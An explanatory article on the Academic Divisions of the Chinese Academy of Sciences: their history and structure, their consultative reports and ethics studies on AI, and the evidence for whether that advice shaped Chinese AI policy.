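# The Academic Divisions of the Chinese Academy of Sciences on AI ethics and risk

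## What the Academic Divisions are and how they differ from other Chinese advisory bodies

The Academic Divisions of the Chinese Academy of Sciences (学部, abbreviated in English as CASAD) are the Academy's whole membership, organised by field. Members hold the lifelong title of academician, the highest academic honour that the Chinese state gives in science and technology. After the November 2025 election there were 908 members and a further 173 foreign members, according to the Chinese Academy of Sciences (2025). Their collective job is to advise, and CASAD's *About Us* describes their role as "the highest advisory body to the State" in science and technology.

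That role includes AI. Groups of academicians write reports on it for the central government, a committee of the Divisions supports research on the ethics of new technology, and several academicians speak about the risks of AI as individuals. Readers abroad tend to see all of this attributed to "the Chinese Academy of Sciences", a name that also covers a large network of research institutes, a university and a Party leadership. A statement on AI from one of these does not commit the others.

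### From running research to advising the state

The Divisions began with more power than they have now. Wang Yangzong (2025) traces the plan for them to July 1953 in *试谈中国科学院学部的初心使命及其历史贡献*, a history written for their seventieth anniversary. That month, the Academy's Party secretary, Zhang Jiafu, proposed involving leading scientists in running the fast-growing institution. The Academy sent 645 letters asking experts around the country for nominations and received 527 replies, which named 665 people. The nominations worked tolerably well for the natural sciences, but the votes in engineering were so scattered that the Academy settled the names with the industrial ministries instead. The Party's propaganda department helped draw up the list for philosophy and the social sciences, which then had their own division. When the Politburo discussed the names in April 1955, Liu Shaoqi insisted that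 Party members, too, must earn their places by scholarship and not by rank. The State Council approved 233 members on 31 May 1955, and the Divisions held their founding meeting the next day. Membership therefore depended from the start on both scholarly standing and the state's consent.

These first members directed research by guiding the institutes' plans and inspecting their work. Until 1966, they also controlled promotions to the rank of associate researcher and above. They had a central role in the national science plan for 1956–1967, under which they helped set up the Academy's institutes of computing technology and automation. Political upheaval then stopped the members' work for more than ten years, until the State Council restored the Divisions in 1979.

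The Divisions' authority peaked soon afterwards. A 1981 charter made the members' assembly the Academy's highest decision-making body. The assembly elected a presidium of 29, which chose the Academy's president. This arrangement lasted little more than two years. The central leadership wanted research to serve the economy, and two teams of investigators recommended changes. In January 1984, Vice-Premier Fang Yi told the assembly, which was losing power over the Academy, that it would now be the state's highest advisory body, a title the Divisions still use.

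The Divisions kept one part of their old role until 1986. From 1981 they reviewed some 60 institutes, about half of the Academy's total, and then the reviews lapsed. According to Wang Yangzong, a historian at the Academy's own university, the Divisions had no direct link to the Academy's headquarters or its institutes by the end of the century. Wang considers this a waste and wants the links rebuilt. The criticism carries some weight because it comes from within the Academy's own university and appears in an otherwise celebratory essay.

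In May 2019, the Academy's institutes of automation and of computing technology issued the Beijing AI Principles with two universities and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a research institute outside the Academy (Liu, Yang and Gao, 2021, *我国人工智能伦理监管需求分析及对策研究*). The two institutes are separate from the Divisions and acted for themselves, so their participation does not make the 15 principles a position of the Divisions.

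Two later changes affected names more than powers. In October 1993 the State Council replaced the title "member of the Academic Divisions" with "academician", and the Politburo Standing Committee confirmed the decision in January 1994. Since 2025 the Academy has been designated a "national science and technology think tank" (国家科学技术思想库), a broader term than the earlier "national science think tank". The designation covers the whole Academy, but the Divisions lead the work under it, according to ScienceNet's *中国科学院第二十二次院士大会*, a news page on the academicians' assembly of July 2026. Much of the visible result so far is publishing. The Divisions have organised four series of books, on policy advice, the direction of research, scientific culture and popular science. Their books on science and technology ethics are in the culture series rather than the policy advice series.

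### Who runs the Divisions, and what they can do

The General Assembly of all academicians is the Divisions' highest body and has normally met every two years since 1994. At the July 2026 meeting, attended by 573 academicians, Hou Jianguo gave the main report and Wu Zhaohui took the chair (Ke 2026, *中国科学院召开第二十二次院士大会全体会议*). Hou is president of the Academy and executive chair of the presidium, the committee that leads the Divisions between assemblies. Wu is a vice-president of the Academy and secretary-general of the presidium's executive committee. So the Divisions are structurally separate from the Academy's institutes, but the same people lead both.

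The Academic Divisions are not independent of the Party. Hou said that over the previous five years the Academy's Party group and the presidium had followed the requirements of the Party's Central Science and Technology Commission and had strengthened Party leadership over the Divisions. Hou also wanted advisory work to start more often from decisions the government had to make. Academicians can propose their own subjects, but they are not outside critics of the state, as members of an independent academy might be.

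Below the presidium sit six divisions, each with a standing committee:

- mathematics and physics
- chemistry
- life sciences and medicine
- earth sciences
- information technical sciences, which takes in computer science
- technological sciences

Of the 73 academicians elected in 2025, 11 joined the division of information technical sciences. A permanent office, the Bureau of the Academic Divisions, handles elections, advisory projects, publishing and the daily business of the presidium and the committees, according to the Divisions' Chinese website.

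Four committees work across the fields. The committee for consultation and evaluation oversees advice to the state. Its chair in July 2026 was the academician Rao Zihe, according to Gan (2026), in *事关国计民生！这个“思想库”如何解决“真问题”*. Bao Xinhe headed the committee for academic work and publishing, according to the Chinese Academy of Sciences' *CAS Members Convene in Beijing for Plenary Session* (2026). Yang Yuliang headed the committee for science popularisation and education, according to Hu (2026), in *院士领衔科普潮！这个“思想库”播撒科学星火*. The July assembly elected academicians to a new presidium, so the holders of these posts may have changed since. The fourth committee, on ethics, writes codes of conduct for academicians, investigates breaches and organises research on science and technology ethics, the Chinese policy term for the values and rules that research should follow.

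CASAD does not regulate AI. CASAD's *History* lists its functions as advising on major scientific questions and plans, promoting policies, reviewing research fields and institutions, running elections and spreading knowledge. The list includes no power to license an AI model, inspect a company or punish a developer. The codes of conduct bind only academicians. Even within the Academy, a different committee, which answers to the Party group, coordinates the governance of science and technology ethics under the Chinese Academy of Sciences' *中共中国科学院党组关于加强科技伦理治理的实施意见（试行）* (2022).

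Wang Yangzong observes, however, that individual academicians have little formal power but a good deal in practice, because the bodies that hand out research money, approve large projects and award prizes keep inviting them to take part or preside, so that the outcome looks scientific. An academician who wants to influence AI policy therefore need not go through the Divisions. Public resentment of academicians' hidden privileges grew, and in September 2022 a central reform commission under Xi Jinping called for a retirement system and for the title to become once more a matter of honour and scholarship.

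### The letter of 1986

In the best-known case of advice becoming policy, four members of the Divisions, Wang Daheng, Wang Ganchang, Yang Jiachi and Chen Fangyun, wrote to Deng Xiaoping, then China's paramount leader, on 3 March 1986. They proposed that China track and study the strategic high technologies that other countries were developing. Deng took the proposal very seriously, and the State Council drew up and carried out a national plan for high-technology research and development based on it. The plan is known as the 863 programme, after the year and month of the letter.

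Each step in that process is documented, from the dated proposal and its named authors to the leader's response and the programme that followed. Few claims of influence by Chinese advisers are so easy to check. In 1981, 89 members had also asked for a state fund to support basic research nationwide. The Academy opened one in 1982, and it grew into the National Natural Science Foundation of China in 1986.

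Yet the 1986 letter is an odd model for the Divisions' current work. Gan, writing in the Academy's newspaper, counts the 863 programme among the Divisions' achievements, in a list that runs from the 1956 science plan to recent work on carbon neutrality and on how AI may reshape the scientific disciplines. In the same article, Rao Zihe describes the Divisions' advice as the collective consensus of dozens or even hundreds of experts rather than a personal view. The letter, by contrast, came from four eminent people who wrote on their own initiative to the one man who could act on it. Its success is good evidence that academicians can influence Chinese policy, but much weaker evidence that a committee report will.

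### Two bodies that outsiders confuse with the Divisions

A third proposal from members of the Divisions led to the Chinese Academy of Engineering. In April 1992 six members, again including Wang Daheng, urged the leadership to found a separate academy for engineering. It opened in June 1994, with 30 academicians of the Academy of Sciences among its first members. Outsiders often confuse the Divisions with this academy or with the China Association for Science and Technology, an umbrella organisation for scientific societies.

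| | Academic Divisions | Academy of Engineering | Association for Science and Technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Highest advisory body to the state in science and technology | Brings engineers' expertise into state decisions | Links the Party and government with people who work in science and technology |
| Members | 908 academicians of the Academy of Sciences | Its own academicians, in engineering | Scientific societies |
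| Route to government | Reports and recommendations to central leaders and ministries | Consulting projects | Its role as the Party's channel to scientists |
| Example on AI | Book on AI in scientific research (April 2026) | Study of AI ethics supervision (2021) | Initiative on AI governance by 16 societies (April 2026) |

The Academic Divisions are easy to confuse with the Chinese Academy of Engineering and the China Association for Science and Technology. The Academy of Sciences and the Academy of Engineering both call their members academicians and elect them in the same season. *Science, engineering academies add members* (Wang Xiaoyu, 2025) reports that they announced 144 new Chinese members in November 2025, 71 of them in the Academy of Engineering. In July 2026 the two academies and the Association held their national meetings in Beijing at the same time. Some people also hold posts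 in more than one of these bodies. Chen Jianfeng and Chen Wei became vice-presidents of the Academy of Engineering that month, under a new president, Zhang Yuzhuo, according to *中国工程院产生新一届院领导班子* (Zhang, 2026), which cites a notice from the Party's Central Committee and the State Council. *王光谦当选中国科协第十一届全国委员会主席* (Gao, 2026) lists both among the Association's new vice-chairs, along with Gao Hongjun, one of the three academicians who led the Divisions' large study of carbon neutrality.

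The 2021 study by Liu Lu, Yang Xiaolei and Gao Wen is an example of the work the Academy of Engineering funds. The money came from two of the academy's consulting projects, one on ethics in engineering and one on the safety and "independent controllability" of new AI. Gao Wen, a computer scientist, is one of its academicians. The study discusses risks already visible at the time, namely forged voices and faces, leaks of personal data, biased and opaque algorithms, and unclear liability for accidents. Its concerns about human control are about driver-assistance systems that people trust too much and an autopilot that pilots could not override.

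They propose that supervision widen in stages, from defects in the technology to conduct online and then to effects on society as a whole, where they place lethal autonomous weapons. They want ethics, policy and law to work together, with ethics committees at national, industry and institutional levels. They also warn that overly strict rules could discourage small companies, and they suggest regulatory sandboxes, in which firms try out new products under looser conditions while the authorities keep the risks in check. This advice comes from three authors and a different academy, so it is not the view of the Academic Divisions.

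The Association works more in public. Wang Guangqian, its chair since July 2026, describes its duty as being a bridge between the Party and government and scientists and engineers. In April 2026, 16 of its member societies, including those for automation, computing and AI, issued a joint initiative on AI governance. They made safety a minimum condition for research and asked that AI remain under human control. *Chinese groups call for global AI governance framework* (Jiang, 2026) reports that, besides familiar harms such as false information and privacy leaks, they named loss of control, self-replication and "autonomous escape" as possible systemic risks. Researchers on advanced AI discuss these systemic risks most, but the catalogue that Liu and colleagues drew up five years earlier does not include them.

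The societies addressed the initiative to scientists everywhere, and part of it is diplomacy. They backed an AI governance body under the United Nations and opposed "technological hegemony" and exclusive "small circles", as quoted in Xinhua's *Chinese scientific groups launch initiative on open, fair global AI governance* (2026). Weeks earlier, the Association and several Chinese societies had announced a boycott of a leading AI conference that had used a United States sanctions list to bar some Chinese scholars from submitting papers. The initiative is good evidence that Chinese scientific societies now talk openly about losing control of AI. However, it is not binding, and unlike the advice the Divisions exist to give, it was not submitted to the Chinese government.

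## Consultative reports on AI and what became of them

The Academic Divisions advise the state mainly in writing. A consultative report (咨询报告) is a study that the Divisions commission from a group led by academicians and then submit to the government. An academician's recommendation (院士建议) is a shorter proposal that one or more academicians send to the state through the Divisions. The Divisions produced nearly 400 reports and recommendations in the roughly ten years to 2025. Only a small share concern AI, and most of those whose contents are public deal with developing it.

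### From choice of subject to print

The first consultation projects began in 1986, and the consultation committee has overseen such projects since 1995. Rao Zihe described who does what in a 2025 interview with the Academy's policy journal, the *Bulletin of the Chinese Academy of Sciences* (*建设战略人才力量 传承“求真”科学精神*). The presidium and the committee plan the programme as a whole. Each division's standing committee chooses subjects, organises the studies and reviews the results, with support from the Academy's policy research institute. Rao wants subjects to come both from above and from the academicians.

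One of Rao's own studies shows how long this can take. In April 2017 the Divisions set up a project on whether recent reforms had made it easier for scientists to spend their research grants. Rao's group used questionnaires, site visits, case studies and comparisons with other countries. The group found that scientists broadly approved of the reforms, but that some had felt little benefit because universities and institutes kept adding their own checks. The findings are among the 2020 texts in volume 19 of the series *中国科学院院士咨询建议* (*Consultation Proposals from CAS Members*, 2026). The volume's preface is dated June 2026, more than nine years after the project began.

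The Academy has published such collections since 2009, under a different name until this year. The delay before publication varies widely. Volume 20 (2026) prints texts from 2021, while volume 23 (2026), with a preface from the same month, prints texts from 2024. Most texts are three to ten pages long. Each gives the name of the academician who led the work and, in a closing line, the year and type of document, but not the date of submission or what the government did with the text.

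Some of the work comes out sooner as journal papers. The *Bulletin of Chinese Academy of Sciences* (2021) ran a column of papers from the Divisions' consultation on science education five years before the 2021 proposals on the same subject appeared in volume 20.

A report's quality has depended heavily on the person in charge. In *An Analysis on the Function of Science Think Tank of CASAD* (2006), Wang Shu and Liu Fengsong, two officials in the Academy office that served the Divisions, complained that academicians generally had to run every stage themselves, from choosing the subject to revising the draft, with too few researchers to help. The result therefore varied with one person's time, knowledge and interests. The support that Rao describes partly answers that complaint. But a report on AI still reflects the academician who led it, and publication under the Divisions' name does not mean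 that 900 members agree with its contents.

### What the AI reports recommend

On 9 July 2026, the Academy presented its first large set of results as a national think tank, in the Divisions' four series. The Academy's official account, *CAS Releases Think Tank Outputs in Beijing* (2026), does not mention AI.

The policy series is a better measure of how much attention AI gets. Volumes 19, 20, 22 and 23 contain 128 texts from 2020, 2021, 2023 and 2024. Five have titles about AI or about people and machines living together, which is fewer than the number that deal with rivers and floods.

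The Divisions' best-known AI study is older than all of these. Zhang Bo, an academician at Tsinghua University, led a group studying the development of AI as a discipline and an industry, and the Academy published an English version of its report in February 2019 as *Recommendations for the Development of the AI Industry in China*. Much of it is about robots. Two Japanese companies, one German and one Swiss held most of the world market for conventional industrial robots. Chinese products were at least five to ten years behind in value for money and in how long they ran without a fault, and Chinese manufacturers depended on other countries for precision gears, motors and sensors.

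Zhang's group thought AI offered a way around this problem. Chinese AI research had started in 1978, two decades after American research, but progress everywhere had been slow enough that the gap was small. China was therefore starting from roughly the same point as the advanced countries in intelligent machines, though not in conventional robots. It could keep up with them or even lead if it moved quickly.

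The group made five recommendations:

- Coordinate research from the top, with a focus on neuromorphic computing, which means hardware modelled on the brain.
- Fund demonstration projects of strategic importance, from assembly lines for fighter aircraft to smart homes for the elderly.
- Help specialised companies make the components that China imports.
- Set up national innovation centres or state laboratories for AI, or make better use of existing ones.
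- Train more people across the boundaries between AI, brain science and other fields.

None of this concerns the safety or ethics of AI. The group wrote about security only in the sense of national security and other countries controlling key technology. It also treated the replacement of workers as a gain. Earlier industrial revolutions had replaced about 5% of manpower, and the group looked forward to machines that could replace up to 60%, without discussing what would happen to the workers.

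Li Qihu's 2021 report on language technology, in volume 20, deals more with risk, though again mostly the risk of falling behind. It opens with national security. It describes how DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, funded software that helps intelligence analysts find hidden information in large numbers of documents. It also describes how the United States restricted exports of language technology and put Chinese companies in the field on a trade blacklist in October 2019. Li's group wanted China to build translation and speech systems centred on Chinese, with particular attention to countries in the Belt and Road Initiative, China's overseas infrastructure programme. Part of that work would be analysing intelligence in many languages.

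The group listed seven weaknesses in the language models of the time, including that their results were hard to explain. It proposed combining deep learning, in which a system finds patterns in data, with knowledge written down by experts. Knowledge graphs, which store facts as links between things, could give a deep-learning model more explainable grounds for its answers. Explainability matters for safety because it is hard to trust or correct a system whose reasoning nobody can follow. Li's group, however, asked for it as a technical improvement, in the same list as better handling of slang and of languages with little data. The group also recommended more AI in the courts to help judges pass similar sentences in similar cases, but did not discuss what should happen when the system is wrong.

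The other four AI titles in the series suggest more interest in AI's side effects. Volume 20 has a text on the challenges of governing a society in which people and machines merge. Volume 22 (2026) has one from 2023 on the challenge ChatGPT poses to the governance of science and education. Volume 23 has one on how to stop content from large AI models polluting human knowledge, and another on preventing local governments from overinvesting in AI computing centres. The free online previews stop before all four texts, so only the titles are openly available. They show that academicians were warning the government about AI by 2023 or 2024. Judging by the titles, the warnings concern education, knowledge and public money, not loss of control over AI systems.

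The most detailed discussion of risk is in a report about finance. In 2020 a group led by the mathematician Peng Shige examined how AI, big data and similar technologies were affecting financial markets, and their report opens volume 19. The group argued that risks had become harder to see and were spreading faster, and that supervision had not kept up. More than ten local regulators had turned to companies such as Ant and Tencent to build their monitoring systems. Peng's group accepted that this worked well in the short run but warned that regulators would not develop their own skills, a few companies would gain an unfair advantage, and supervisory data might leak. It proposed that independent specialists help with supervision so that companies would not be supervising a market in which they also competed. The same conflict of interest arises when AI developers test their own models, although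 Peng's group was writing only about finance and also wanted to extend China's lead in the industry.

In 2026 a Divisions advisory project on AI in scientific research examined AI as an academic subject. One of its groups published a paper in the June issue of the Bulletin, in a column that opened with a *Preface of National Think Tank in Science and Technology* (2026). The group defines the AI discipline as the study of AI's theories, methods, systems, applications, ethics and governance. If universities adopted that definition, AI students would have to learn about its risks as part of their subject. But ethics is not among the group's four main recommendations, which are stronger foundations, closer links with other disciplines, more applications and better training.

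The column has continued since. The October 2026 issue of the *Bulletin of Chinese Academy of Sciences* includes a paper on 20 fundamental scientific problems in AI up to 2035. A working group of the Academy wrote the paper, so it does not count as advice from the Divisions.

### How to tell whether a report changed policy

The Divisions say that their advice shapes national decisions. To show that a particular report did so, one would need evidence that the report came before the policy, that the policy repeats the report's specific proposals and not only widely shared aims, that officials acknowledge the report's influence, and that no other source better explains the similarities. There is good evidence on all four points for the letter that prompted the 863 programme.

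Wang Shu and Liu Fengsong's paper is a rare attempt to check consultative reports in a similar way. It compares two reports on HIV/AIDS with what the government did afterwards. The virologist Zeng Yi led both reports, and the Divisions submitted them to the State Council in February 2000 and March 2004. Some of the government's later actions closely matched the reports.

| Proposal in the reports | Later state measure |
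|---|---|
| A leading group under the premier or a vice-premier (2000) | A State Council committee under Vice-Premier Wu Yi (February 2004) |
| More money for prevention (2000) | Annual central funding up from 15 million to 100 million yuan (from 2001) |
| Condoms, clean needles and trials of methadone for people at high risk (2000) | Methadone trials (2003), promotion of condoms (2004), more needle exchange (2006 plan) |
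| Education aimed at the countryside and young people (2004) | At least five permanent notices in every village, and targets for awareness among pupils (2006 plan) |

The third row is the most persuasive evidence that Zeng's group influenced policy. Any adviser would have asked for more money and better leadership, but few people were proposing free needles and methadone in China in 2000. These measures were controversial and conflicted with some of the laws and policies of the time, and critics accused the group of tolerating vice. The group's proposal therefore probably contributed to the government's later decision to adopt them.

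The evidence on the other points is weaker. Wang and Liu quote no official who credits the reports. Zeng's group had drawn on successful programmes abroad, which the health ministry could have studied for itself. Government officials also worked with the group, so some of the reports' ideas may have come from the ministries. The 2004 report even urged the government to carry out measures in its own five-year plan. Wang and Liu conclude that the reports had an important influence, but admit that, for institutional reasons, nobody can establish how far the state adopted the advice. Both worked for the office that organises the Divisions' reports, and Wang ran its life sciences section, so they were judging their own institution and, in Wang's case, their own department. Their comparison makes it likely that the reports helped, but it cannot show how much.

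They also called for a system to track what happens to reports after submission. Without one, Chinese advisers usually point to written instructions (批示), leaders' notes on documents they receive, as evidence of influence. In a note, a leader may order a ministry to act, ask it to look into the matter, or record only that he or she has read the paper. Outsiders can rarely tell which, because the government seldom publishes the text. Advisers have an incentive to play up these notes, and some advisory bodies list instructions and actual adoption under a single heading in their records of achievement. Even when a leader warmly approves of a report, the ministries may already have made their decision. A written instruction is therefore good evidence that a report reached a leader, which many never do, but not that it changed anything.

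### Zhang Bo's study and the 2017 AI plan

Any influence the Divisions had on AI policy would most likely appear in the State Council's New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan (*新一代人工智能发展规划*) of 8 July 2017. The plan aimed to give China an early lead in AI and has guided much of the country's AI policy since. Zhang Bo's study covers similar topics.

Zhang's group probably finished its study before the AI plan came out in July 2017. The English version appeared 19 months after the plan and does not give the date the Divisions submitted the study. But the latest year it cites is 2015, and it refers repeatedly to the "Made in China 2025" manufacturing programme without mentioning the AI plan, which a group writing about AI policy after July 2017 would be unlikely to omit. This evidence suggests that the group finished between 2015 and mid-2017.

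The two documents are similar mostly in general ways. Both present AI as a chance for China to catch up or take the lead, and both stress hardware as well as software, but many people in Chinese science and industry held these views at the time. The group's distinctive proposal was to build the national effort around neuromorphic computing. The State Council mentions brain-inspired AI as a promising field, but names five others as the focus of AI's development: learning from big data, combining media such as text and images, collaboration between people and machines, collective intelligence, and autonomous systems.

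The computer scientist Pan Yunhe described the same five directions in very similar terms in a 2016 article. The article was about a study of what Pan called "AI 2.0", which Pan had led at the Chinese Academy of Engineering from 2015. Like Zhang's study, it came before the plan, but only Pan's matches the plan on these five directions, so it better explains the plan's technical priorities. Zhang's study may still have added to the general case for a national programme, but its published version mentions no response from officials that would support even that.

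The plan also calls for laws, ethical norms and a system of safety supervision for AI. Zhang's published recommendations contain nothing on these subjects, so this part of the plan must have come from somewhere else.

The influence of the later texts is even harder to test. The academicians' proposals on AI content polluting human knowledge date from 2024, and China's internet regulator published draft rules on labelling AI-generated content in September of that year. The two may be connected, but volume 23 gives only the year of the proposals, so we don't know which came first.

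## Ethics studies, symposia and statements on AI

The Divisions' best-documented study of AI ethics cites the call for research into the ethical problems of AI in the State Council's 2017 AI plan. Their ethics committee funds such studies and runs a regular symposium, and in 2018 it issued a statement in its own name on gene-edited babies. Studies and symposium talks give the views of their authors and speakers, so only statements that the committee itself issues represent its position.

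### Three committees with similar names

The Scientific Ethical Construction Committee (科学道德建设委员会) has been the Divisions' ethics committee since 1996. Hu Haiyan, an aerospace engineer who headed it in 2025, described its work that year in an interview with the Bulletin, *胡海岩：加强科技伦理治理 遴选培养优秀人才*. The committee commissions several studies of science and technology ethics each year and hosts one symposium. Its codes of conduct cover only academicians, so it has no authority over junior researchers at the Academy's institutes.

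The Academy's research integrity committee (科研道德委员会) has a very similar Chinese name but addresses all the Academy's researchers and students. On 10 September 2024 it issued eight reminders on using AI in research, *关于在科研活动中规范使用人工智能技术的诚信提醒*. Researchers may use AI to search the literature, polish their language and help make figures if they check the results and declare which tool they used and how. The committee opposes passing off AI-generated data as experimental data, letting AI write whole papers and using it to write peer reviews. It also tells researchers to use only AI services registered with the state. The reminders include no penalties and leave training to each institute.

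The science and technology ethics committee (科技伦理委员会), which answers to the Academy's Party group, holds a general assembly every two years, usually in late June, according to the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The computer scientist Zeng Yi (not the virologist of the same name behind the HIV/AIDS reports) has chaired the committee's AI panel since 2021. BrainCog's *Advisory and Working Groups* also lists Zeng on the AI group of the national ethics committee and on the national expert committee that issued China's 2021 ethical norms for AI. Zeng can therefore take part in national policy without going through the Divisions.

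The Academy's page on this third committee also includes comments by outside scholars. In March 2023, after thousands of experts called for a pause in developing systems like ChatGPT, a scholar at the Institute of Philosophy of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences argued that a pause could be used to analyse the risks and then find acceptable forms of research, rather than simply to stop work. The Academy of Social Sciences is a separate body, so the comment is not a statement by the Academy of Sciences or its Divisions.

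### The 2021 study of AI ethics

The Divisions funded the study that Zhang Zhaoxiang, Zhang Jiyu and Tan Tieniu published in November 2021 as *人工智能伦理问题的现状分析与对策*. Tan is an academician who specializes in computer vision. Zhang Zhaoxiang worked with him at the Academy's Institute of Automation, and Zhang Jiyu is a legal scholar at Renmin University. Judging by its number, the project appears to have begun in 2018.

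The authors start from a classification by the philosopher James Moor, who distinguished four kinds of machine by their relation to ethics. Some merely have ethical effects, some have safeguards built in, and some can apply ethical rules to new situations. A full ethical agent would have free will and make moral decisions as a person does. The authors argue that current AI has no free will and cannot bear responsibility, so they treat it as a tool. They then list ten risks:

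- threats to life and health from faulty systems or badly chosen design goals
- discrimination
- loss of privacy
- opaque decisions that people cannot understand or challenge
- false news, deepfakes and filter bubbles
- hidden collusion and other damage to market competition
- a shift of power towards algorithms, for example in lending and pre-trial detention
- harm to workers' rights, and mass unemployment
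- security flaws that could halt factories and traffic or threaten national security
- AI weapons

Their example of the first risk is the Uber self-driving car that killed someone in Arizona in 2018. They say the sensors had not failed. Uber had designed the system to ignore objects it classified as leaves or plastic bags, because braking for them would make the ride uncomfortable. The example fits their view of AI as a tool, because people had made the bad trade-off between comfort and safety.

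That view also limits what they look for. None of the ten risks involves an AI system that pursues its own aims or resists human control. They come closest when they include algorithms whose goals go wrong (目标失范) among the causes of ethical risk, but they do not develop the point.

The paper argues for treating AI as one part of a social system whose other parts can also change, rather than treating AI and human rights as opposed and concentrating on restraining the technology. If an AI system has weaknesses, for instance, a regulator can require more training for the people who operate it. The paper proposes a five-part remedy based on this approach.

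The education proposals extend well beyond engineers, and include better public understanding of AI, ethics training for scientists, lifelong education for workers who may lose their jobs, and schooling that depends less on memorising knowledge. The proposals on ethical norms include detailed rules for each important field, regular national assessments of new applications, and ethics committees inside research institutes and companies that would follow a system from design to use.

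They favour privacy-protecting methods such as federated learning, which trains a shared model without collecting everyone's raw data in one place. They also want research on making algorithms safer, fairer and easier to explain. They call on China to enforce its new data laws and legislate on self-driving cars, but to study when risk assessments, algorithm audits and certification are necessary before requiring any of them.

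On international cooperation, the authors want China to help write global rules and take responsibility for the ethics of its AI. They also want China to have more influence over international standards, partly to get Chinese patents included and give Chinese companies an advantage. So even the Divisions' work on ethics has an industrial purpose, like Zhang Bo's report, though it takes risk far more seriously than his report did.

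### Why a Bulletin article is not a position of the Divisions

The study appeared in the Bulletin, in a special section on the governance of science and technology ethics. The same section includes a study of gene editing by Wang Huiyuan, Li Pengfei, Xu Lijuan and colleagues (2021), *基因编辑技术伦理治理探讨*, which the Divisions also funded. Li and Xu worked for the bureau that runs the Divisions' daily business, while none of the AI study's three authors did. Both papers carry their authors' names and mention the Divisions only as a funder or an employer. Neither the funding nor the staff involvement shows that the Divisions adopted the papers' conclusions.

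Most articles in the journal have an even looser connection to the Divisions. Volume 40, Issue 4 (2025) of the *Bulletin of Chinese Academy of Sciences* marked the Divisions' seventieth anniversary with a history and interviews with the heads of their four committees. It also printed seven articles on AI and society. Two deal with social order and with jobs and incomes. The others concern ways to promote artificial general intelligence, venture capital, support for AI companies, China's leadership in global governance, and how China might use differences between American and European regulation. The journal presents these seven articles in a section separate from the anniversary material, as their authors' work rather than the Divisions' view of AI.

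### How the study compares with state policy

The national expert committee on AI governance issued its *Ethical Norms for New Generation AI* on 25 September 2021, and the Ministry of Science and Technology's *《新一代人工智能伦理规范》发布* (2021) gives the full text. The norms set six basic requirements and 18 specific ones for people who manage, develop, supply or use AI. They offer guidance and name no penalties.

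The study came out about two months after the norms and cites them, so its publication could not have influenced them. Its access dates are mid-July for most of the other online sources but 27 September for the norms, so the citation was probably added to a nearly complete draft. The researchers may have shared their ideas with officials earlier, but the paper does not mention it.

The study traces all five parts of its remedy to the eight principles that the same expert committee had published in June 2019, so it mostly restates and extends government policy. By its rough count, more than 40 codes of AI ethics already existed worldwide, and these largely agreed on safety, privacy, responsibility and putting people first. Liu Lu, Yang Xiaolei and Gao Wen also proposed ethics committees at several levels that year, in their study for the Academy of Engineering. Where the same ideas appear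 in state policy, they could have come from any of these sources.

The general offices of the Party's Central Committee and the State Council issued the 2022 *Opinions on Strengthening the Governance of Science and Technology Ethics* (关于加强科技伦理治理的意见) a few months after the study, so the study could have influenced them. In his interview, Hu called the Opinions a milestone and said that implementing them would require strict ethics review in universities and research institutes. This resembles the study's proposal for ethics committees, but so does the advice of Liu and colleagues.

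The Opinions, unlike the study, called for a national society for science and technology ethics, which finally opened at Fudan University on 27 November 2026. Gao Yali (2026) reports in *中国科技伦理学会成立 梅宏院士担任首任理事长* that its first president is Mei Hong, a computer scientist and academician. The society comes under the China Association for Science and Technology, not the Divisions, but will do work similar to theirs. It plans to study ethical problems, help write norms and standards, and advise on policy, according to Liu Yin (2026) in *凝聚跨学科力量 服务国家科技伦理治理*. At its first conference, the professor Jiang Xiaojuan said that technology ethics had consensus but lacked action, because its principles came without concrete ways to measure compliance.

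The government's April 2026 trial measures on AI ethics review are meant to close that gap. They set out procedures for applications, ordinary and simplified reviews, expert reviews and emergencies, as China Daily's *Ethical oversight aims at AI for common good* (2026) explains. Reviewers must consider six areas: human well-being, fairness, controllability, transparency, accountability and privacy. Five of these closely match basic requirements in the 2021 norms, and transparency appears elsewhere in them, so the norms are a much more likely model for the measures than the Divisions' study is.

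| Subject | Divisions' study (November 2021) | Ethical norms (September 2021) | Trial measures (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness and privacy | Two of the ten risks | Basic requirements | Areas of review |
| Human control | No specific proposal | People may refuse AI services, leave them or stop the system | Controllability is an area of review |
| Review of AI projects | Ethics committees in institutes and companies | Developers review themselves | Set procedures for review |
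| Checks on algorithms | Study the need for audits and certification | Monitor and assess risks | Support services for testing and certification |
| Education | Reforms for the public, scientists, workers and schools | Everyone should improve their ethical literacy | Not an area of review |

The study and the measures match most closely on testing and certifying AI systems. The measures also give priority to AI that can shape public opinion and to highly autonomous systems that make decisions affecting safety or health, and both subjects are among the study's ten risks. But the measures came more than four years after the study, and these ideas had spread widely by then. China Daily names earlier ethics rules from 2023 as the basis for the measures and does not mention the Divisions. The study passes the test of influence applied to the consultative reports on timing, but it has no acknowledgement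 from officials. The norms explain most of the similarities better.

The state's norms on human control are stronger and more definite than anything the Divisions' researchers proposed in their study. They require AI to remain under human control at all times and give people the right to stop a system while it is running.

### What the symposia have covered

The ethics committee held its symposium 14 times between 2011 and September 2025. The 2019 meeting followed the scandal over the first gene-edited babies, and much of the discussion was about biology. Fang Quyun (2019) summarised the speeches for the newspaper *Guangming Daily* in *科学研究怎样守好伦理之门*.

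Zhang Zhaoxiang, who was probably working on the AI study at the time, warned there of two dangers. One was that if people who label training images keep linking women with housework, an AI system may identify a man doing housework as a woman cooking. The other was that AI was learning to suit young people's wishes so well that they might feel freer and more comfortable with robots than with other people. The second danger is not among the ten risks in the 2021 study, but the 2026 measures give priority to human-machine systems that affect behaviour, emotions or health. Zhang raised the subject early, although nothing connects the speech to the measures.

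Other speakers disagreed about how strict the rules should be. The academician Xu Zhihong called for clear penalties and a national authority with legal powers. Liu Zhao, a legal scholar at the Academy's university, admired the United States' tolerance towards new technology after a fatal crash involving a self-driving Tesla, and argued that ethical rules should protect scientists instead of restraining them.

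The biologist Chang Zengyi asked the meeting not to confuse science and technology ethics with research integrity. What counts as ethical may change as people understand a technology better, whereas integrity concerns professional conduct and needs fixed rules. The distinction helps in judging the later symposia because the committee works on both subjects.

The first international symposium took place in Shanghai on 14 October 2024, according to CASAD's *2024 Science and Technology International Ethics Symposium Held in Shanghai* (2024). Hu told the Bulletin that more than ten well-known ethics scholars from abroad attended and that participants reached some agreement on AI and the life sciences. Hu did not say what they agreed on, so the meeting is poor evidence of any position on AI risk.

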